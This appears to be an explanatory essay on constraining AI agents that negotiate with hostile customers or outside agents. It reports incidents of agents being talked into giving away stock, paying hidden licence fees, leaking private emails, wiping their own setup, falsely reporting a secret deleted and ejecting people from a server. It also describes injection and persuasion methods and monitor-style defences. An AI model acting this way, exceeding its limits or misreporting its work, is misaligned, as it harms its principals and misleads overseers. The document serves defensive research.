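# Constraining how an AI agent deals with users and other agents that may be hostile

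## The parties, the attacks and the kinds of constraint

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files. Companies now use agents to deal with customers, and private users have begun to have them deal with strangers to book a hotel, find a flat or get an insurance quote. Some of those strangers will try to take control of the agent, extract private information from it or talk it into a bad deal. Constraining the agent means limiting, from outside the model, what a hostile party can send to it, learn from it or make it do. Developers also train models to refuse suspicious requests, which helps, but constraints have to work when that training fails.

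### Two cases

Every exchange of this kind involves an agent, a principal and a counterparty. The principal is the person or organisation whose interests the agent should serve. The counterparty is the user or outside agent that the agent deals with, and it may be hostile to the agent or to its principal.

The first example is a shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds and gift cards when a delivery is late or damaged. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats this as a system of three actors: an employer, an agent that works for it, and outsiders who may mislead the agent. The shop is the principal and the customer is the counterparty. A customer might claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm unless one does. Most customers are honest, but the agent cannot be sure which ones are not.

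The second case comes from *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), with a few details added. A traveller who lives in Paris asks her personal assistant, an AI agent, to plan a trip to Berlin next month for under 2,000 euros. The assistant can read her calendar, contacts, financial records and health information. It can send email and change her calendar. It can also make payments, as in a similar example from *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025). To book anything, it has to talk to a travel company's agent. The traveller is the principal and the company's agent is the counterparty, which may be cooperative, merely self-interested, or hostile.

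Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" differently, to mean those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model and the users who talk to it, in roughly descending order of trust. By that definition the shop's customer is a principal, though a junior one, and the agent ought to look up his order when he asks. But anyone protecting the shop's money has to plan for customers who lie, and for that purpose the customer is a counterparty. The travel case doesn't raise this difficulty. When a model negotiates for one person against an AI agent representing another, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests or having to obey it.

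### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives the system prompt (its deployer's standing instructions), the user's messages, retrieved web pages and other agents' messages as a single sequence of text. From that text, it predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sees a similar flaw in language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National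 Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts the resemblance but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a cure exists. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction between commands and data that databases already make and language models lack.

Developers tag parts of the text to show their source, such as the user or a tool. However, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style, which a stranger can imitate, than from its tag.

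Some researchers want to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed the first quantitative measure of this separation. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture to rotate the embeddings of data, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, so the same word has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. This should make the two easier to tell apart. However, the model still relies on a learned tendency to separate them, whereas a database follows a rule. Somebody must also decide beforehand which text counts as data. In a statement that Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

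David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that a low-privilege attacker tricks into acting for him. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputies. If they cannot fix this one, they have to reduce how often the trick works and how much damage it does. David C would put more of that effort into deterministic checks, which ordinary code performs without a language model. For example, code can cap the refund that any one customer receives, and the cap holds however persuasive the customer's story is.

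### Injection and persuasion

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, the shop's customer types that the agent should disregard its earlier rules and approve his refund. This fits NIST's definition because his words are combined with higher-trust instructions, such as the system prompt. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, notes in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that a user can also cause a direct prompt injection by accident.

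In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will later read, so he needs no access to the agent itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him for interview. For the Berlin trip, the hidden line might be in a hotel's web page. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the agent's user.

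The seller's agent partly fits both descriptions. It resembles an indirect attacker because it is a third party and the traveller is the one who stands to lose. But it also writes directly to the assistant and reads the replies, as the hostile customer does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party misleading the model with malicious instructions in the conversation, which covers the seller's agent but not the hostile customer. For choosing constraints, what the attacker can see and do matters more than the label, and in those respects the seller's agent is close to a direct attacker.

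The seller's agent might write that only two rooms remain at this rate and that most visitors to Berlin prefer the premium package. This message contains no instruction, hidden or open, and it may be true. It is ordinary persuasion, and Abdelnabi and colleagues list the usual forms as selective framing, artificial urgency and misleading claims. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) similarly distinguishes embedded instructions that hijack an agent's behaviour from planted content that corrupts its beliefs. The Decoder reports that Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in their catalogue of "traps" for agents, separate hidden commands from emotionally charged or authoritative wording that distorts an agent's reasoning.

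An injection works because the model gives a stranger's text authority that the text doesn't have. In persuasion, the model correctly identifies the speaker as a seller but gives the seller's claim too much weight. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would therefore be immune to injection but just as vulnerable to persuasion.

Real attacks mix the two. OpenAI reports that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, in which fraudsters trick employees into handing over passwords or money. The seller's agent might write that its booking system requires a passport number before it can quote a price. This is both a factual claim and a request, worded as any clerk would word it. To screen it out, a filter would have to determine whether the claim is true, which OpenAI likens to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

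### Three harms

An attack on the travel assistant can end in an unauthorised action, a disclosure, or a decision that serves the counterparty.

An unauthorised action is one that falls outside the agent's task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a trip to Paris, in which a compromised flight-search tool returns its results with an instruction to authorise a payment of 500 dollars to the attacker's account. While planning the trip to Berlin, the assistant might email the traveller's contacts, or delete a meeting to free up a more expensive week.

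A harmful disclosure is harder to define, because the assistant has to disclose some information to do its task. For example, a hotel can't quote a price without dates. A disclosure is harmful when it reveals something the task does not require, such as the traveller's street address or her list of medicines. The shop's assistant might reveal another customer's order or its system prompt. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* mentions an agent that should return a summary of customer records but sends the raw records after a prompt injection.

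The outside agent can also steer the assistant into booking the premium package for 1,950 euros when a plainer hotel would have suited the traveller better, even though the assistant takes no forbidden action and stays under budget. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish this from a cruder version, in which the outside agent talks the assistant into breaking a limit that the user set. A program can catch the cruder version by comparing the booking with the budget, but recognising steering within the budget requires some idea of what a good booking would have been. This makes it the hardest of the three harms to catch with deterministic checks.

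One harm can also lead to another. A seller that learns of the 2,000 euros can set its price accordingly, because the figure is a fair guess at the traveller's reservation price, the most she would be willing to pay.

NIST also counts loss of availability among attackers' aims, and *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* describes attacks that trap an agent in loops without making it believe anything false. For the travel assistant, such attacks mainly waste time and money, and capping the length of the exchange limits the waste.

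### Four things to restrict

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks and defences by the boundary that fails first, which is the one between user and agent in the shop example and between two agents in the traveller example. This helps with diagnosing a failure, but a designer needs to know what can be restricted: what comes in, what goes out, who carries the messages, how long the exchange runs and with whom.

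Some constraints apply to the messages an agent receives. The system can run each message through a classifier, a model that judges whether the message is acceptable, and block or flag those that are not. It can give the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools or private data, and keep it away from the privileged model, which has both. Or it can replace free text with a structured protocol, a fixed list of fields and permitted values. The seller's offer then arrives as a room type, a price per night and a cancellation policy, and the seller has no field in which to put the remark about what most visitors prefer.

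Some constraints limit the data and actions that go out from the assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues reduce the traveller's data before the assistant sees it, so the assistant cannot leak the details they remove. Her home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", her age becomes "adult", and her medication list is reduced to a food allergy if meals are the only concern. The refund cap limits outgoing actions, as does a rule that the user must confirm a payment. OpenAI borrows two terms from older security work to explain that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Restrictions on incoming text limit the source, while those on outgoing data and actions limit the sink and remain useful even if an attacker gets past the restrictions on incoming text.

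An intermediary is a person, program or separate model through which messages between the agent and its counterparty must pass. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that holds the user's long-term profile has no direct contact with outsiders. It delegates to a temporary agent that has only the data for one task, and a fixed set of rules governs what passes between that temporary agent and the outside service. A program used as an intermediary can't be persuaded, but it handles a seller's free-form text poorly. A language model can handle such text but has the weakness described above, so the designer must ask what it could do once hijacked. A person is slow, and fraudsters have long experience of deceiving people.

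The traveller can limit whom her assistant deals with and for how long. She can restrict it to sellers she has approved, cap the number of messages, or have the system discard the temporary agent when the task ends. Discarding the agent helps against attacks, described by Jing and colleagues, that plant text in an agent's memory, where it keeps affecting the agent after the conversation ends. If the system deletes both the agent and its memory of the conversation, it also deletes the planted text, unless someone has already copied that text into the permanent profile.

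All of these restrictions block useful things as well as harmful ones. Researchers who test a constraint therefore usually report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their stated goal, and task utility, which is how well the agent still does the job it was given. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that answers nobody has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

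### Why a conversation is harder to secure than a document

Suppose that the assistant only had to read the hotel's web page. The text would be fixed by the time the assistant read it, so anyone who planted something there would have had to guess how the assistant would react. The system could also settle the steps in advance from the traveller's request alone: open the page, extract the price, and compare it with the budget. The page would then supply values but could not change the steps. Abdelnabi and colleagues observe that earlier secure designs assumed the steps could be settled in advance, and that this assumption fails in open conversation between agents.

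In a conversation, the seller's agent replies that the hotel is full on the 15th but has rooms from the 16th, and asks whether the traveller could move her dates and how many beds she needs. A competent assistant checks the calendar, answers the question and perhaps rearranges the trip, so an outside party is legitimately directing part of its work. Under Anthropic's document, the model should treat instructions in outside content as information and not as commands. This is sound but incomplete, because the assistant must still judge which requests to grant, and the other party can try to influence that judgement through persuasion.

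The counterparty also sees every reply and can adjust. If the assistant withholds the home address, the seller's agent can ask which station would be convenient, then how early the traveller could get there, then whether she would like a taxi to collect her. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, needs only the patience to keep asking. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the danger accumulates across messages, because each question looks like normal business and a filter that judges messages one at a time may pass all of them. The shop faces the same problem when a customer starts with a late parcel and works up in small steps to a full refund.

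The narrow subject of the conversation does help the defender. Booking a room takes a small vocabulary of dates, prices and conditions, and a system can refuse everything else. A seller's agent held to that vocabulary can still quote a false price, but it can say very little to justify it. A search assistant's language can't be restricted this way because it has to read whatever the web contains.

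## Deciding how much contact to allow

Before choosing a filter or an intermediary, someone has to decide whether the agent should deal with outsiders at all, and how freely. That depends on who can reach the agent, what they would gain, what the agent can see and do, and whether anyone could undo any harm.

The shop's risk is fairly low. Anyone who has placed an order can reach the agent, and a dishonest customer stands to gain a refund or a gift card. The agent can read order records and pay out money, but the cap on refunds keeps each loss small enough for the shop to absorb. However, if the agent reveals another customer's address, the shop can't undo that. The traveller faces more risk. When her assistant searches the web for hotels, anyone who can publish a page can reach it, and the assistant can read her health information and make payments. She can cancel a refundable booking, but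 she can't undo a disclosure of private information.

### Who can reach the agent, and what they would gain

In November 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put an agent named Claudius in charge of a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. It ordered stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, the agent kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of staff could write to it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. Over several hours and more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule against charging, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By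 then it had lost more than 1,000 dollars.

The journalists gained snacks and some amusement. A risk estimate based only on what a customer could earn would have missed them, since a bag of crisps doesn't justify exchanging 140 messages. The spending limit didn't help much either. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with 1,000 dollars and could spend up to 80 dollars per purchase on its own. That limited its payments, but it could still give away the stock by changing the price. A minimum price enforced by ordinary code would have prevented this.

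Attackers who do want money may ask for very little at a time. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, on a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for the library would find it. They also placed text off-screen, where people wouldn't see it but agents would read it. This text told the agent to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error.

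Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it against the page in a closed environment with no real money. It tested 26 models, and four paid: two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Flash) and two of Meta's older Llama models (3.2 and 3.3). Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that he suspected the attackers had chosen sums of one to five dollars to stay within agents' usual spending limits. If he is right, agents with a limit on each payment also need a limit on total spending.

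Zscaler sells protection against such attacks. Its result counts models, not attempts, so it doesn't show how often any of the four would pay, or that the page has fooled a real agent. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat the fake site's address as authoritative. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. The traveller could therefore reduce this risk by giving her assistant the addresses of the hotels and booking services she already trusts.

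People can also reach an agent under a false name. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents through ordinary conversation and email. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Each had an email account, an account on the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

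One researcher changed their Discord display name to the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent compared the account's permanent user ID with the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. The agent had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

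The agent made the right check once but did not repeat it. Code that compares user IDs before passing on any privileged request would make the check every time. However, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that even a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder may take there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

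### What the agent can see and do, and whether anyone can undo it

A cautious designer should assume that a counterparty can get anything the agent can read, even if the agent has refused a request for it. In one of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email, but forwarded the whole email when asked, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, another agent gave him a list of 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine unrelated emails.

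Nobody can recall an email after a stranger has read it, but other damage was easier to repair. One researcher told an agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, with the researcher's approval but without its owner's. The owner reinstalled the software. However, the agent had reported that the secret was gone, while the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. An owner who relied on that report would have had no reason to look. Whether harm can be undone depends partly on whether someone notices it, and an agent's own account of what it has done is weak evidence.

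The study documents eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted. These counts don't give a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that the weaknesses existed and didn't record every unsuccessful attack. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from the agent's communication channels. The study is therefore weak evidence about a carefully configured agent, and better evidence of what may happen when strangers can talk freely to an agent with access to nearly everything, which is roughly what a hurried owner might set up.

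When an action is hard to reverse, the simplest precaution is to keep the agent from completing it alone. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the same shopkeeping agent at work in the company's offices. There, Anthropic gave it a web browser to compare prices but no payment interface, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb from 2025 provide a short checklist for deciding what an agent can see and do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

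An attacker can steal private data by putting instructions in text that the model reads. The model follows them, finds the data, and sends it to the attacker through an outgoing channel. Removing the attacker's text, the access to private data, or the outgoing channel prevents this particular theft, however readily the model follows malicious instructions.

The travel assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions. It can read the traveller's private records, it reads untrusted messages from the seller, and it can send email. A thief wouldn't need the email, because the assistant's replies to the seller can already carry data out. Any agent that talks to a counterparty has to read its text and send text back, which meets two of the conditions, so the only one left to remove is access to private data.

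Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than data theft. Its example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The rule's wording, which appears in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, is that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
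- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a calendar entry, a file or a bank balance. According to Blockchain.News' summary, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The traveller can drop any one of the three. Without A, the assistant reads her private data and makes bookings, but only through services whose content she trusts. Without B, it talks to any seller but has only the city, dates and room type, and can't access her bank account. Without C, it reads the seller's offer alongside her calendar and recommends a hotel, and she writes the reply and makes the booking herself. Only the second arrangement lets the assistant converse with a stranger, and it is close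 to the temporary agent that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

The shop's agent reads customers' messages, consults order records and pays refunds, so it has all three properties. Having a person approve every refund would defeat much of the agent's purpose. A sensible compromise is to let the agent pay refunds under the cap and send larger ones to staff, but this carries some risk that the rule, read strictly, does not allow.

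Zscaler's payment test shows where the two rules differ. The test agent read a hostile page and could send money, and the scam worked without any private data. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover this case because it concerns data theft. Meta's rule does if the designer counts a payment tool as a sensitive system, which seems right.

Some harms can occur even when an agent follows both rules. Meta's limit applies within a session, but text can persist between sessions. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions disguised as the customs of invented holidays. The agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being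 asked. Clearing the private data before the next session wouldn't have removed the link.

Neither rule does much to prevent wasted resources. One agent's mail server stopped working after a researcher sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. An agent with no private data and no payment tool can still run up its owner's bill by talking for too long.

### Bad deals without an injection

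A counterparty can also take advantage of an agent that leaks nothing and breaks no rule. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this, among other things, in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented customers, and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. Each assistant had to find a business that offered certain items and amenities, exchange messages with it, and pay for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

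They scored a purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the average price is 20 dollars, V is 40. An assistant that pays 18 dollars for the right meal earns its customer 22 dollars, but if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she wanted, the same purchase loses her 18. Failing to check a requirement can therefore cost the customer 40 dollars in value, far more than failing to haggle would.

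In one experiment, some businesses wrote manipulative descriptions that claimed false awards, cited invented reviews, or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injections, and the stronger of the two versions announced an emergency and told agents not to contact anyone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. (Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, names Sonnet 4 instead.) GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the manipulation, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often got GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulator. The two small models also paid more to businesses that merely claimed awards or popularity.

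A seller could do better by replying quickly. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. Sonnet 4.5 had resisted the manipulations but still took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a model that is very hard to manipulate can still choose poorly among offers.

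Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, so the bias alone isn't proof that customers lost money. But in a separate experiment, customers did worse as their assistants saw more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility in the restaurant market fell by about 4 per cent for GPT-4o, by 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led assistants to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

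No checklist of dangerous capabilities would catch this, because nothing unauthorised happens. The traveller could have ordinary code hold back all offers until three have arrived, then present them to the assistant together. This might work, since the stronger models chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test it. She would have to wait longer, and a room might sell out in the meantime.

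### How far better models change the answer

All the constraints above make an agent less useful, even when it is handling honest messages. A model that recognises manipulation by itself avoids this loss and can also deal with tricks that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. On this view, constraints are a temporary substitute for good training, and companies should loosen them as models improve.

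Decent evidence supports this. In Zscaler's payment test, 22 of the 26 models didn't pay. In the simulated market, the models that fell for almost everything were mainly older or smaller ones. One of the OpenClaw agents rejected more than 14 variations on an attack that used fake authority tags and role-play. Anthropic reports that its shopkeeper became much better at honest business after it got newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and that money-losing weeks became rare. Willison, who coined the trifecta, noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which lets the agent take many steps without asking the user first, the default in several plans for its programming agent, Claude Code. He took the change as a sign of real confidence. Meta's rule is also temporary. It applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection".

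The vending machine had a second round, however, in which Anthropic upgraded the newsroom's agent to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise it as chief executive. For a while both agents refused to lower prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story forged a company document and board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The first agent passed these on to the chief executive, which accepted them, and everything was free again.

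Anthropic had seen a similar weakness in its own offices. The agent acting as chief executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. The company hadn't added any special defences, and it told the newspaper that this version had fewer safeguards than the one it sells, so the results may understate how well newer models would do. Anthropic also suspected that the agent lost track of its goals as the conversation grew longer.

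Persistence is the more general problem. If a model resisted 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the model resisted 99.9 per cent, the chance over 100 attempts would fall to about 10 per cent, but over 1,000 attempts it would again be about 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near copy of it, which helps the defender, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. About half the time, the agent refused the instructions of the researcher who wrote the false constitution. He reworded them, sometimes using what he had learned from the refusal, and the agent eventually complied in every case.

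How much a more attack-resistant model helps depends on the size of the worst loss. If a shop loses 30 euros whenever an attack succeeds, cutting the success rate to a tenth cuts its losses to about a tenth, and it can reasonably allow freer conversation. When a single success would expose a patient's records, the owner has to consider the chance that at least one attempt ever works, which falls much more slowly if attackers can keep trying.

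Who measured the resistance also matters. Microsoft's researchers tested several companies' models in a simulation, using manipulative text they had written beforehand. Zscaler tested other companies' models, but it sells protection. Anthropic judged its own product, although it invited outsiders to attack it. All of these results concern models available by July 2026 and may not hold for later ones. Developers often publish prompt-injection results in a model's system card, the safety document released with it. Anyone relying on such a figure should check whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, how many attempts each attacker had, and whether the attacker could change the attack after a refusal.

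### From no contact to open conversation

The possible arrangements run from no contact at all to unrestricted talk, with a form, a mediated exchange and a screened exchange in between.

If the assistant is allowed no contact, it works only from what the traveller gives it and from sources she trusts. It might draw up a shortlist from a guidebook and leave her to write to the hotels. Banning contact makes sense when the harm would be permanent and the benefit small. An agent that manages someone's medical records, for instance, has no reason to talk to a travel company. For most bookings a ban is too strict, because it leaves the traveller to contact the hotels, which is the tedious part of the job.

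A form lets the counterparty fill in certain fields and nothing else. It suits routine business whose terms both sides know in advance, such as pricing a double room for three nights or refunding a numbered order. Ordinary code can check every answer, and the counterparty has nowhere to put a sales pitch or a hidden instruction. But a hotel that is full on the 15th can offer the 16th only if the form has a field for other dates.

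In a mediated exchange, the counterparty can write anything, but an intermediary reads it and passes on only what the agent needs. This is worthwhile when the other side's questions are hard to predict and the agent holds data worth stealing. For example, a seller can explain that a hotel is being renovated, and the assistant learns that breakfast is unavailable without reading the seller's words. Mediation slows each message and loses some detail. The seller may also deceive the intermediary, so the intermediary should have as little access as possible.

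In a screened exchange, the agent reads the counterparty's own words after a classifier has passed them. The conversation stays fluent and each check adds little overhead, which suits a shop with thousands of customers and a cap on every refund. It is a poor choice for guarding anything irreplaceable, because the classifier can't distinguish a polite, false claim about a missing parcel from a true one, and a customer whose message is blocked can send another.

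Open conversation gives the agent the best chance of being useful, because it can respond to unexpected questions and offers. It is reasonable when the agent holds nothing private and can do little that matters, as when it only tells customers the opening hours. A known counterparty with a contract and a reputation to lose may also deserve more freedom than a stranger, if the agent can verify who it is. The newsroom experiment was arguably another good use of open conversation, because Anthropic wanted to find out how the agent would fail and the failures did little damage.

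This order of exposure assumes that the agent has the same powers at every level of contact. An agent that can make unlimited payments may be at more risk when it communicates only through a form than an agent with no tools is in open conversation, because a single false price could cost it a lot of money.

A principal can also use different arrangements for different parts of a relationship. The traveller could have a temporary agent that knows only her dates discuss rooms with the seller, then receive the final offer through a form and approve the payment herself. The shop could let customers talk freely about late parcels but handle every refund through a form that checks the order number and enforces the cap. A customer could then send 140 messages telling his story without changing the refund the form allows.

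## Reading hostile messages through a separate model

The intermediary in an exchange can be a second language model. A hostile seller can hijack this model as easily as any other, so the design has to ensure that it can do very little if hijacked.

### How the split works

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided the assistant into a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller, which is ordinary software. Suppose that a hotel has written to the traveller and she asks her assistant for a summary. The system then works as follows:

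1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the hotel's latest message. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name MESSAGE-1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model orders a summary of MESSAGE-1. The controller puts the hotel's text into a prompt and runs the quarantined model on it.
4. The controller stores the result as SUMMARY-1 and reports that the summary is ready.
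5. The privileged model tells the controller to show SUMMARY-1 to the traveller, and the controller puts the text on her screen.

The privileged model chooses every step without reading any of the hotel's text. Even if the quarantined model follows an order in the message to forward the traveller's emails, it can't send them because it has no email tool. It can still write a summary that is false or designed to trick her. Willison describes a summary with instructions for the user to paste a block of scrambled text, which is really her own data, into a stranger's website.

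*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an injected quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, and the system then sends the reply as planned. The notes leak even though no action was added. This attack works only if the quarantined model's prompt contains private data, which is a good reason to keep such data out.

Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model sees only names. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He called the whole scheme "pretty bad" because it is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its purpose.

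### Six patterns, and which of them suit a conversation

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes Willison's split among six ways to build an agent. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

- Action-selector: the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results.
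- Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Hostile text can corrupt the contents of a call, such as the body of an email, but can't add a call.
- Map-reduce: a separate, isolated model reads each document and returns something as limited as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the results.
- Dual LLM: this is Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model.
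- Code-then-execute: the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models, and the system runs it.
- Context-minimisation: the system turns the user's message into a request, such as a database query, then deletes the message so that it can't influence the wording of the answer.

For a customer-service agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. Both suit the shop's live conversations, because the customer can phrase his complaint however he likes while the model only picks an action such as "look up the order" or "start a return". But the agent will turn away an honest customer whose request nobody foresaw.

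For a booking assistant, "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends the dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern. The assistant plans to query several hotels and choose the best, and a quarantined model rates how well each one fits. This works for a single round of quotes. Map-reduce would also work there, since one hotel's message couldn't affect how the system reads another's. But a plan fixed in advance can't handle a hotel that answers with a question. The dual LLM can handle a longer exchange if the privileged model chooses its next step after each message, which requires it to learn something about what the message says.

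### Tracking where data came from

Willison's split keeps hostile instructions away from the privileged model, but an attacker can still change the values that model uses. Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper (2025) points this out with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who has tampered with the notes can make it return his own. The privileged model will then send him the document without seeing the address.

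CaMeL is a code-then-execute design that deals with this by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python, which a purpose-built interpreter runs. The interpreter tags each variable, so if the notes are untrusted, an address extracted from them is untrusted too. A rule can then forbid sending email to an untrusted address unless the user approves. However, somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and a user who has to approve too many messages may start approving all of them.

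*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that also attaches labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted. Another records who may read it, which matters more for what the agent may reveal. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy, such as a rule that no payment may depend on untrusted text.

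In FIDES, the privileged model, called the planner, chooses one call at a time, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. It sees trusted results directly. The system hides a result behind a variable name only when showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. The planner can open a variable, but if the content is untrusted, the planner's whole context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential calls from then on.

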